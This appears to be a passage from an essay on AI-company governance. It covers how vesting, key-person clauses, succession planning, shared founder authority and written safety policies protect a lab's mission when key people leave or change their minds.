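Companies usually try to keep skilled people through vesting, where employees earn their shares over several years. Someone with $40 million of shares vesting evenly over four years gives up $20 million by leaving after two. But a rival can offer to replace the $20 million, as Microsoft was willing to do for OpenAI's staff in 2023. Vesting also can't prevent illness or death. And it may persuade people who have stopped believing in the mission to stay for the money, while giving everyone a reason to want faster growth.

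A key-person clause protects investors or lenders if a named person leaves, for example by letting them withhold the next payment or demand a vote on the company's future. Some companies also buy insurance that pays out if a key person dies or becomes too ill to work, which gives them time to find a successor. The clause may leave a company with less time, because funding could stop just when the company needs it. It also gives the named person more power, since a threat to resign would put the company's funding at risk. At a company like Safe Superintelligence, where investors are paying mainly for Sutskever, a formal clause might add little because everyone already knows how much the company depends on him.

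Succession plans work best against a sudden loss of skill. A company can prepare deputies, make sure that more than one person understands each critical system, and decide in advance who takes over. Thinking Machines had a new chief technology officer when it announced the old one's departure. In 2023, OpenAI's directors had chosen an interim chief executive but had not made sure she would publicly defend their decision. If a board plans only for skill, it may also choose a successor with different aims. Boards that care about a mission should therefore look at what candidates did when the mission conflicted with money or speed, since almost any candidate will praise it in an interview.

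Shared authority is the main protection against a founder's change of mind. Anthropic's founders share it through the Class F vote, while at xAI nobody could stop Musk. But sharing authority slows decisions, and it helps only if those who share it are willing to disagree, which Anthropic's close-knit founders have rarely had to do.

Written procedures can outlast everyone who wrote them. OpenAI restricted Astra in August under a policy that lists dangerous abilities in advance, and staff could apply it without knowing what any departed safety leader would have wanted. But someone had to decide that the early evidence was serious enough for the policy to apply. A company's leaders can also usually rewrite a policy, as Anthropic's did with its pause commitments. A rule in the charter is harder to change, but only if the people who must approve the change care enough about the mission to refuse.
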